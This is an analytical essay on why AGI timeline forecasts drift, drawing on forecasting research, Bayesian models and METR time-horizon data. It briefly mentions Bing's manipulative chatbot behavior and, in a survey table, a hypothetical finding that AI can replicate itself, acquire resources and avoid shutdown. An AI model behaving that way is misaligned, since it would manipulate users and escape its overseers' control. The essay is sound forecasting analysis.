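Rabin and Schrag describe how one person can do the same thing alone. A teacher may reasonably use what they know of a student to interpret an unclear exam answer, but it is a mistake to then treat the grade as new evidence about the student. Similarly, a forecaster who already expects AGI soon may reasonably interpret an ambiguous demonstration as real progress. If they then cite the demonstration as a further reason to expect AGI soon, they have counted their original belief twice.

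A more selective error is to notice alarming news and ignore reassuring news. Another commenter on the article claims that many people whose p(doom) only rises pay no attention to alignment research. The commenter cites as evidence a survey in which researchers gave very different timelines when asked the same question in two ways, but conceded after rereading it that the survey was narrow and might not persuade anyone. The survey is at most weak evidence that people lack a model, and it doesn't show that worried people are worse than others.

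Carlsmith's account of early 2023 shows how easily people worried about AI can find confirmation in the news. He recalls Google's "Code Red" over AI, Microsoft's announcement of a race, and the strange and manipulative behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, all of which resembled things worried people had predicted. But companies might announce a race whether AGI was five years away or thirty, so the announcement may be weak evidence about the date. Bing's behavior is better evidence about whether developers can control AI than about when AGI will arrive. Carlsmith notes that some news was also better than pessimists expected, including how much sympathy the public showed for their concerns, so someone who remembered only the alarming news would have a less accurate record.

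### Who becomes a forecaster

Published forecasts may be too early even if every forecaster weighs new evidence fairly. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and especially into AGI research. ("Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, not expecting it to go well.) In the project's data, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field, although the samples for that comparison were small and ambiguous.

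AI and AGI researchers also made 29 of the 41 public predictions since 2000 in the data. AI Impacts concluded that predictions were probably too early, by on the order of decades, though it admitted that people who work on AGI may give earlier dates because they know more about it.

People may also be more likely to publish an early date than a late one. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this makes public statements less than a decade too early overall. That estimate and the two-decade gap come from an older and smaller field, so it would be a mistake to adjust a current forecast by twenty years because of them.

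The same kind of selection could affect AI safety. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to give up another career to work on its risks, or to spend months on a timelines forecast. The people who do either will tend to expect AGI sooner, even before they see any new evidence.

Selection makes a group's dates too early, but it makes them drift only if the group's membership changes. If five forecasters say 2050 and five newcomers who say 2030 join them, the average moves from 2050 to 2040 without anyone changing their mind. This could distort surveys and lists of experts, but it can't explain why one person's median moves, as Lifland's did.

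### Sceptics and worried experts over eight weeks

A 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute bears more directly on whether worried people update differently. The project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

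The participants spent eight weeks in April and May reading, forecasting and debating, including in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

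Neither group persuaded the other. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Both sides could summarize their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Six of the eleven worried people lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, although GPT-4 had just come out. Three of the six said that governments and the public had responded better than they expected. This is some evidence against the charge that worried people accept only alarming news, but the group was small and the reassuring news was mostly about policy. Someone can be fair about policy news and still ignore signs that AI progress is slow.

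Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how particular events would change people's minds. The table shows how many in each group would become more concerned, less concerned, or neither if each event happened by 2030.

| Event | Concerned group: more / less / no change | Sceptics: more / less / no change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 8 / 3 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 2 |
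| The computing power needed for top results in a major AI field falls a hundredfold within a month | 7 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 4 |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 6 |
| Someone finds a solution to alignment | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 3 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0 / 8 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 6 |

The concerned participants said they would respond to good news as well as bad. On several questions, the sceptics were more likely to say that their views would not change. This need not be stubbornness, since some events may give them little information.

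These answers are a weaker test than they seem. The researchers asked for each person's estimate if an event happened, but calculated the estimate for the case where it didn't. For example, a concerned participant (alias Yael) started at 22.9%. She gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities in the first row, and said that finding them would raise her estimate to 30.5%. Her listed estimate if they didn't was 19.4%, the figure needed for the weighted average to equal 22.9%. Numbers calculated this way can't show whether people fail to update downwards, or whether Yael would really go down to 19.4% at the end of 2030.

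In the last row, all eight concerned participants who answered said they would become less worried if the named researchers did. One of them, Riley, would go from 30% to 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably respond this way more because they expect trusted peers to have learned something than because they want to fit in. Updating for that reason is sensible, but it could lead people to count the same piece of evidence several times.

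Blake, one of the sceptics, complained that the concerned group didn't adequately consider longer timelines or more benign outcomes. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The 405-year gap therefore mostly reflects disagreement about when such AI would gain power over the world. The figures for 2100 don't show whether the groups also disagreed about the chance of such AI arriving by an earlier date, such as 2040.

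Rosenberg and colleagues measured revisions to estimates of risk, not to dates, and they did not assign people to be worried or unworried. Neither their project nor the experiments that Rabin and Schrag review isolate an effect of pessimism on forecast dates, so the size of the alleged bias is still a guess. A better test could borrow Darley and Gross's design. Researchers could give some forecasters alarming material about the consequences of AGI and others reassuring material, then show everyone the same evidence about AI progress and compare how far their dates moved.

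### Other reasons for early dates

Worried people may forecast early dates because they noticed the evidence sooner. Carlsmith says he knew people who took scaling laws seriously well before ChatGPT. Someone who did so in 2020 could have concluded both that AGI was closer than most people thought and that there was little time to make it safe. Their reading of the evidence would then have caused their fear, rather than the reverse.

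This reply gains some support when people who were once unworried move towards the views of the worried. Carlsmith argues that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards the truth. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore usually expect to become less worried over time, and if they keep becoming more worried, something may be wrong with their view. But people may also move because they are copying the worried, in which case their agreement adds little support. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had read much of the case for concern and barely moved, so early access to the arguments can't fully explain the difference in p(doom).

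Kokotajlo and Lifland have both moved their medians later at times, which also fits poorly with a bias so strong that contrary evidence has no effect. Forecasters who update asymmetrically could still make such revisions, but critics then need to show that the revisions were too small.

People who look forward to AGI can also predict early dates. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking, self-serving bias and the planning fallacy (people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take) among the possible reasons why AI researchers expect it soon. Companies raising money have an interest in saying that AGI is near, as do researchers who want their work to matter. The Maes-Garreau law is an old suspicion that people predict important technologies will arrive shortly before they expect to die, but AI Impacts doubts that this has had much effect on forecasts of human-level AI.

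Even if fear distorts how people read the evidence, it could make their forecasts too late rather than too early, through wishful thinking. Someone who expects AGI to kill them has good reason to hope it is far off, and may look for reasons to believe it is. Carlsmith says he is more sceptical about doom in his gut than in his explicit reasoning.

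## The case that one-way drift can be rational

Slow updating, bias and competent forecasting can all produce a long run of revisions in one direction. People who defend forecasters whose AGI dates keep getting earlier argue that frequent small revisions one way can balance rare large ones the other way, as in the example of the election and the newspaper. However, their standard model is about p(doom) and needs some changes before it applies to dates.

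### How worry can grow while nothing happens

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends growing worry with a model of a race between AGI and a solution to alignment. With a 5% chance of a solution each year and AGI exactly thirty years away, p(doom) starts at 21.5%. If the first year passes without a solution, p(doom) rises to 22.6% because only twenty-nine years remain. If someone finds a solution, it falls to zero. The forecaster faces a 95% chance of a 1.1-point rise and a 5% chance of a 21.5-point fall, so the expected change is zero.

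If no solution is found, the small rises bring p(doom) to 36% after ten years, 60% after twenty, and 95% with one year to go. The forecaster has a 60% chance of seeing ten rises in a row. An onlooker would see someone growing steadily more afraid. But starting at 95% would have been a bad mistake, because in this model there is a 78.5% chance that someone finds a solution in time.

The model needs a deadline, since p(doom) rises only because the time left to find a solution is shrinking. Suppose instead that AGI and a solution are equally likely to arrive in any given year, and that these chances stay constant. Then p(doom) is 50% today and will still be 50% after a decade in which neither has arrived. So people who become more worried each year for this reason must also think AGI is getting closer.

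Carlsmith relays another example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They have an 80% chance of passing the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero.

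The person in the boat thinks they will survive but still expects to become more worried, because they will find out whether there is a waterfall before they can find out how big it is. This is an exception to Carlsmith's rule that people should expect to move towards what they already think is true. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI work the same way. If someone thinks that AGI is likely by 2070, that the danger from it is small, and that good evidence about the danger will come late, they should expect their worry to grow for a while and then fade. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two points, so if someone passes the mark and jumps to 50%, the jump needs another explanation.

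### A year without AGI makes the date later

In these examples, an uneventful stretch moves the forecast in the direction people fear. With arrival dates it does the opposite. Write F for the probability that a forecaster had given to AGI arriving in a period that has now passed without it. The forecaster must remove that probability and scale up the rest. The new median is therefore the date by which the old forecast had reached a probability of

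F + 0.5 × (1 − F)

If F was 10%, the new median is the date that used to be the 55th percentile. The same formula works for any other quantile. For example, replacing 0.5 with 0.1 gives the new date by which the probability reaches 10%. The formula never gives a percentile lower than the one put into it, so learning only that AGI has not arrived can move a quantile later but not earlier.

How far the median moves depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability that AGI arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet.

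| Forecast at the start | Median at the start | Median after ten years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% hazard rate every year | Year 13.5 | Year 23.5 |
| Arrival spread evenly over 20 years | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| Hazard rate of either 10% or 2%, equally likely | Year 13.6 | Year 30.3 |

With a constant hazard rate, the median time until AGI stays the same. A person who thinks the hazard rate is always about 2.3% a year can say "thirty years" every year without contradiction, though Yudkowsky complained about forecasters who do this. When arrival is spread evenly over twenty years, the hazard rate doubles from 5% in the first year to 10% in the eleventh, so the median date moves later by half a year for each year without AGI. The last forecaster doesn't know which of two hazard rates is right, and ten years without AGI are evidence for the lower one. Over those ten years, their median date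 moves almost seventeen years later.

Tom Davidson built an AGI forecast from yearly probabilities of this kind. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors"* explains that he multiplied together the chances of AGI not arriving in each year up to 2036, given that it had not arrived before, and subtracted the product from one. His central estimate was 8%. Each year that passes without AGI removes one factor from the product, so the probability of AGI by 2036 can only fall unless something else changes the remaining factors.

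Forecasters make the same adjustment to other questions with a deadline. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis (2023) notes that they regularly lower their forecasts of whether a head of state will die or a war will break out before a given date, just because time has passed. For AGI, this rational drift makes arrival by 2035 less likely and the median date later, so a forecaster whose date moves earlier must have had news.

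### Frequent good news and rare bad news

The news can be that something other than AGI has failed to happen. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that adds 18 years to the expected arrival date, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. If no obstacle appears, the expected date moves two years earlier, after allowing for the year that has passed. The expected change is

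0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 2 = 0

The odds are the same as in the earlier example of one-point rises and nine-point falls, so the chance of five shortenings in a row is again 59%. A forecaster who makes no mistakes is therefore more likely than not to look like someone who keeps underestimating AI.

The dates in this model are means, because the mean arrival date obeys the same rule as a probability. Suppose the mean is 2051 at the start of 2027 and at most one obstacle can appear. Until one does, the mean falls by two years every year, so it would reach the current year in 2035. The forecaster must therefore think there is a 43% chance that no obstacle appears and AGI arrives in 2035. The other 57% of the distribution lies between 2055 and 2069. This kind of drift can't continue indefinitely, because AGI is due after eight years without an obstacle.

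Economists call a similar situation a peso problem. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that an unlikely but extreme outcome can affect prices so much that markets look flawed when they are not. The name comes from Mexico, where interest rates in the 1970s reflected a risk of devaluation for years before the peso fell in 1976. Anyone who looked only at the years before the fall would have thought the traders too gloomy. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* models traders whose expectations are rational but whose forecast errors still seem predictable. Similarly, someone who studies AI forecasts from a period without a major obstacle will find that most revisions shorten the timeline. The weakness of this defence is that it can excuse almost any run of revisions, since a period without the rare event tells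 us little about how likely the event was.

Lewis thinks it is normal for news to be more likely to move a forecast one way than the other. He was replying in part to a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky said that a sane person's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk". Lewis's example is someone who, in January 2022, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. That person should expect the next piece of evidence to favor Macron. They might move to 63% if it does and to 54% if it doesn't. For the probability-weighted average to be 60%, the favorable evidence must have a two-thirds chance.

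That chance follows from the sizes of the two changes, and ordinary evidence may produce much less drift. Suppose each piece of evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of the biased reader. Someone who is 60% confident should expect five favorable pieces in a row only about 5% of the time, compared with 3% for coin flips. Even someone who is 90% confident should expect it only 7% of the time. A long run is likely only if bad news is much rarer and much more powerful than good news.

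Lewis's argument also implies the wrong direction for many AGI forecasts. He says that probabilities above 50% should usually rise and those below 50% should usually fall. Someone who gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance should therefore have expected that number to fall more often than it rose. If it kept rising, either the most likely observation was a worrying one, as in the boat example, or the evidence repeatedly surprised them.

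Lewis shows that when other forecasters move towards the view of people who expected AGI early, this is only weak evidence that those people were right, though they sometimes take it as proof. Suppose the consensus gives each of ten events a 90% chance, an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. In those nine cases the consensus moves towards the overconfident forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of everyone else. But the consensus has the better (lower) Brier score, a measure of squared error, at 0.180 compared with 0.196 for the overconfident forecaster.

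Lewis's argument about date forecasts fits AGI better. Waiting times tend to have a long right tail, so the mean date will usually move earlier, towards the most likely date, and occasionally jump much later. The obstacle model is a simple case of this. But the argument applies to means, and most published AI timelines are medians.

### Why medians behave differently

Suppose someone puts 40% on AGI arriving in 2030 and 60% on 2060, so their median is 2060. When they learn which date is right, their median has a 40% chance of becoming 2030 and a 60% chance of staying at 2060, which averages 2048. They can therefore predict that their median will move twelve years earlier on average. They still shouldn't move it now, because 2060 is the correct median of what they believe. Their mean is 2048 from the start and has no predictable drift.

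If we reverse the weights, the median is 2030 and the expected median after learning the truth is 2042, so we should now expect the median to drift twelve years later.

A median can also drift on average without moving steadily in one direction. In the first example, the median most likely doesn't move at all. More generally, if a forecaster learns the exact date all at once, there is by definition a 50% chance that it falls before their median (as long as they don't put a lump of probability on the median date itself). With a long right tail, the moves to later dates will be larger, so the average drift is later, and the tail gives no general reason for medians to creep earlier.

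Medians can also hide a steady drift. In the obstacle model, if no obstacle appears, the forecaster's mean goes 2051, 2049, 2047, 2045, while the median goes 2057, 2055, 2035, 2035. The median drops 20 years between the second and third forecasts because another year without an obstacle pushes the probability of arrival in 2035 above 50%. A reader who saw only the medians would probably think that something more dramatic had happened.

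Comparing medians for different milestones causes a similar problem. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a discussion of forecasts on the website Metaculus, points out that the median time between two events need not equal the difference between their median dates. Suppose two milestones have three equally likely pairs of dates: 2030 and 2031, 2032 and 2040, or 2034 and 2036. The median dates are 2032 and 2036, which are four years apart, but the gaps are one, eight and two years, so the median gap is two years.

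### Learning how fast AI improves

A forecaster may also revise in one direction because they began with a reasonable but mistaken estimate of the pace of progress. Suppose AGI requires 100 units of progress. In 2020 a forecaster expects 2 units a year, which puts AGI in 2070, and holds this view as firmly as if they had observed that pace for ten years. AI then advances by 5 units every year. Each year the forecaster averages the new year's progress with that of all earlier years, including the ten imagined ones, and divides the remaining progress by this average to get a new date. From 2020 to 2025, their yearly forecasts are 2070, 2063, 2058, 2055, 2052 and 2050.

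This pattern looks just like partial adjustment, but the forecaster gave every result its proper weight. Each year they thought progress was as likely to fall short of their estimate as to exceed it. Someone who knew the true pace would have said 2040 from the start and could have predicted every revision. But the forecaster's own estimates gave five fast years in a row only a 3% chance, so the run is also evidence that they held their original view too firmly.

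Something like this may explain the correlated revisions that Nordhaus took as a sign of inefficiency. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) gave simulated Bayesian forecasters historical US data and let them learn how interest rates and economic growth behave. Their forecasts showed the same main patterns of error as those of real professionals. In a further simulation, the economists generated the interest rates themselves, so they knew how persistent the rates really were. Forecasters who initially expected too little persistence under-reacted, and those who expected too much over-reacted. Neither pattern appeared when the initial beliefs were centered on the truth. Even after seventy years, the simulated forecasters were very far from the truth.

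This is a good reason not to infer carelessness from correlated revisions alone. Farmer and colleagues also note, however, that learning is fast when a variable repeats a regular pattern, or when its fluctuations are steady in size and don't last long. How well the defence works for AI depends on how much forecasters could learn from each year's evidence. If scaling laws had already made the pace of progress clear by 2020, forecasters had little excuse for still discovering it in 2024. But if test results are weak evidence of how much work remains before AGI, we should expect forecasters to learn slowly.

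Rational learning may also explain only part of a run. In the early 1980s, after the United States tightened its monetary policy, currency markets repeatedly underpredicted the dollar's strength. Karen Lewis's *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* models traders who are only gradually convinced that the change will last. Her simulations accounted for about half of the underprediction.

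### Naming the bad news in advance

After a long run of shortenings, anyone can claim that they had been prepared for bad news that never came. The claim is much more convincing if the forecaster said beforehand what the bad news would be, how likely it was and how far it would move their date. These numbers have to fit together. If good news moves the expected date s years earlier and bad news moves it L years later, the probability of bad news must be

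s / (s + L)

With s = 2 and L = 18, this gives bad news a 10% chance. If the forecaster thinks the worst plausible news would add only three years, that chance must be 40%, and the chance of five shortenings in a row drops from 59% to 8%. A forecaster who thinks bad news would barely change their mind therefore can't claim that a long run of shortenings was to be expected.

This makes some real revisions easier to defend than others. If we treat Lifland's medians as means for a rough check, a 10% chance of news that added nine years could balance his move from 2032 to 2031. His move from 2050 to 2038 would need a 10% chance of news that added 108 years. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved even faster in 2020. The AI Futures Project lists his median as "maybe" 2050 early that year, and by November he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. These are different events, but such a large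 shift is more likely to have come from learning something surprising or rethinking the question than from repeatedly seeing no obstacle. One possible surprise was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the middle of that year.

Probabilities for a fixed date make the commitment easier to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes how one forecaster raised the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If the forecaster had thought there was a one-third chance of seeing evidence strong enough to justify 30%, not seeing it should have lowered the forecast to 7.5%. Publishing that lower number in advance would have let readers see whether the forecaster was prepared to move in both directions.

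Gregory Lewis explains that, with enough resolved questions, calibration can help distinguish rational drift from sluggishness. Events that a forecaster rates at 80% should happen about 80% of the time. If the first forecasts on each question are well calibrated but later ones become more and more underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters can't test their AGI forecasts this way directly, but they can test their forecasts of the obstacles they name. If someone lists thirty independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of appearing by a stated date, about three should appear. The chance that none does is only 4%, so a forecaster who sees none should suspect that the obstacles were less likely than they claimed.

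## How far a new AI model should move a forecast

AI companies release new models every few months, and each one is usually better than the last. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that every better model should shorten a forecaster's timeline, and that if it doesn't, either the old forecast or the new one was probably wrong.

The commenter compared AI progress to a biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Each toss stands for a new model, and heads means that the model keeps up with scaling laws. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.8³, or 51.2%. Once the first toss has come up heads, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

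The arithmetic is sound. A tail would have ended the run and cut the chance to zero, so the expected chance after the toss is 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 0% = 51.2%. This equals the chance before the toss, as conservation of expected evidence requires. But the commenter assumes everyone knows the coin's bias, so each head leaves one fewer toss to win but gives no new information about the coin. Nobody knows how likely AI is to keep up with scaling laws, and a forecaster looks at a new model largely to estimate that likelihood.

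Others replied that a model can turn out worse than expected, as expected or better than expected, and that one that performs as expected need not change anyone's forecast. One of them pointed out that a model can beat its predecessor and still fall well short of what scaling laws predict. To settle the argument, we need to ask how probable the same result would have been if progress were slowing down.

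### What expected successes can justify

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the current trend in AI capabilities continues and a 30% chance that it slows. They think transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 if the trend continues and a 15% chance if it slows, so their overall forecast is 46.5%. They also think the next model has a 90% chance of being on trend if the trend is continuing and a 50% chance if it is slowing.

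An on-trend release therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favor of the continuing trend. It raises the probability of that trend from 70% to 81%, and the forecast from 46.5% to 51%. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and lowers the forecast to 29%.

The forecaster gave the on-trend release a 78% chance, so it was "as expected", but it still moved their forecast by almost five points because it made a slowdown less likely. The reply on LessWrong is right only about results that are equally probable whether the trend continues or slows. A new model being better than the last one is close to such a result. If it has a 99% chance when the trend continues and a 97% chance when the trend slows, it raises the forecast from 46.5% to 46.7%.

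More on-trend releases bring the forecast to 55%, 57%, 58% and, after the fifth, 59%. It can never pass 60%, because that is the forecast of someone who is certain that the trend continues. The forecaster has a 42% chance of seeing five on-trend releases in a row, so five rises would be nothing strange, but together they add only 12.5 points. If the forecaster assigns about five points to each year near the median, the median moves two and a half years earlier. (This treats the releases as close together. Time that passes without transformative AI would pull the forecast down.)

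A more general limit holds however many hypotheses the forecaster has. The probability that H and E are both true can't exceed the probability of H, so

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A result that the forecaster considered 90% likely can raise a forecast from 46.5% to at most 51.7%. Someone who goes from 46.5% to 75% after such a result either did not really consider it 90% likely or has changed their mind about something else.

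In the example, the forecast can rise above 60% only if the forecaster is surprised or adopts a different model of AI progress. Suppose the forecaster moves five of the seventy percentage points on the trend continuing to a third possibility, that progress is accelerating, and gives transformative AI a 90% chance by 2032 if it is. The forecast starts at 48%. A release far above trend has a 50% chance if progress is accelerating, 5% if the trend continues and 1% if progress slows. If one appears, the forecast jumps to 70%, higher than any number of on-trend releases could take it. The forecaster gave such a release only a 6% chance, and other releases should, on average, lower the forecast to a little under 47%.

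A forecaster who had never considered acceleration could not get to 70% by Bayes' rule. They would have to revise their set of hypotheses.

Surprises of this size do happen on particular tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had predicted that models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028. How far this result should move an arrival date depends on how much transformative AI needs this ability.

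### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most is in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time people need for it. METR times skilled people on software and reasoning tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model may take more or less time than a person.

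METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Whether recent models beat the trend depends on which trend a forecaster expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, has a horizon of about an hour. The table projects that horizon forward at two rates and compares the results with METR's estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 dates from January 2026, and the others come from the version of METR's data file that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used in October.

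| Model | Release | Projected, doubling every 196 days | Projected, doubling every four months | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.6 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.8 hours | 5.2 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |

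The intervals for all four models lie entirely above the slower trend. They all include the faster trend's projection, and two of the models fall almost exactly on it. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already suggested a faster rate, with a doubling every three to five months since 2024, though from only six data points. A forecaster who took that suggestion seriously in early 2025 had little reason to revise their forecast after these releases, while one who was confident in a seven-month doubling time had good reason to.

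The four results are also weaker evidence than they look. METR tested the models on much the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks would affect all the results. The starting point is uncertain too, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 106 minutes.

The most recent values are the least reliable. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. The best models now fail few of the tasks, so the suite can't clearly separate a very good model from an even better one. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from about five hours to sixty. At a success rate of 80%, the same model's horizon is only about 70 minutes.

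Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, was relatively easy, and the later growth should count for more. More broadly, Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no scale of AI capability is like Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, so it is hard to say whether a model was a big leap or a small one.

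Another test gives some independent support for the growth rate, but not for the length of the horizon itself. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, but estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. At that doubling time, the difference equals only eight months of progress.

### From test scores to transformative AI

A larger uncertainty is how long a horizon transformative AI would require. Suppose it is a month of work, or 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach that horizon in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. If the requirement is a year of work, or 2,000 hours, the dates are November 2027 and January 2030. Another model on the 89-day trend would help a forecaster choose between the growth rates, but not decide whether transformative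 AI requires a month-long or a year-long horizon.

Lifland and colleagues looked beyond time horizons in August 2026, partly because they said it was unclear what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether time horizons will double faster as AI improves.

METR cautioned from the start, in 2025, that although AI was plainly improving fast in some sense, the models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. Naam has since compared projections with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, AI handles real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after a correction for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from a general index of AI capability are 41 and 33 times longer,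 respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and specialists can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the projections three or four times too long.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or twenty months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projected horizon did. If he is right, a model can stay on the benchmark trend while progress on real work slows.

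Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies target these fields because automatic checks make it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. This training could keep scores on trend even if AI were making little progress on the harder-to-check work that transformative AI also needs.

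This makes an on-trend release weaker evidence. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of an on-trend release even if progress is slowing is 80% instead of 50%. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.125, and the release raises the forecast from 46.5% to 47.6% instead of 51%. It now takes five such releases to move the forecast as far as one did before. A miss also moves the forecast less, lowering it to 39% instead of 29%.

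METR began to address the problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

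METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. We would not expect this if training were improving only the skills that computers can check, so the change is some evidence that progress carries over to other skills. But three steps on a rough scale can't establish a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure.

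### New evidence and second thoughts

A trend can also change without any new model. When METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and altering 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it had mostly remeasured the same models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, so a forecaster who had taken that interval seriously should have moved only a little. *METR Time Horizons* describes the new pace as tenfold growth a year and says it suggests a three-year median for AGI, but expects growth to slow. A forecaster who had already reacted to GPT-5 in August 2025 should update only on the difference between the two measurements.

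METR's report on Anthropic was a different kind of news because it drew on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, on Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%. The result surprised them, so the limit on updates from expected results did not apply.

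Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that the finding was foreseeable. It notes that Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had already reported a total speedup of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the unreleased models. Readers who trusted Anthropic's number learned of an increase from 1.7 to 1.9, while those who didn't learned that outsiders with access to the company's data had reached a similar conclusion.

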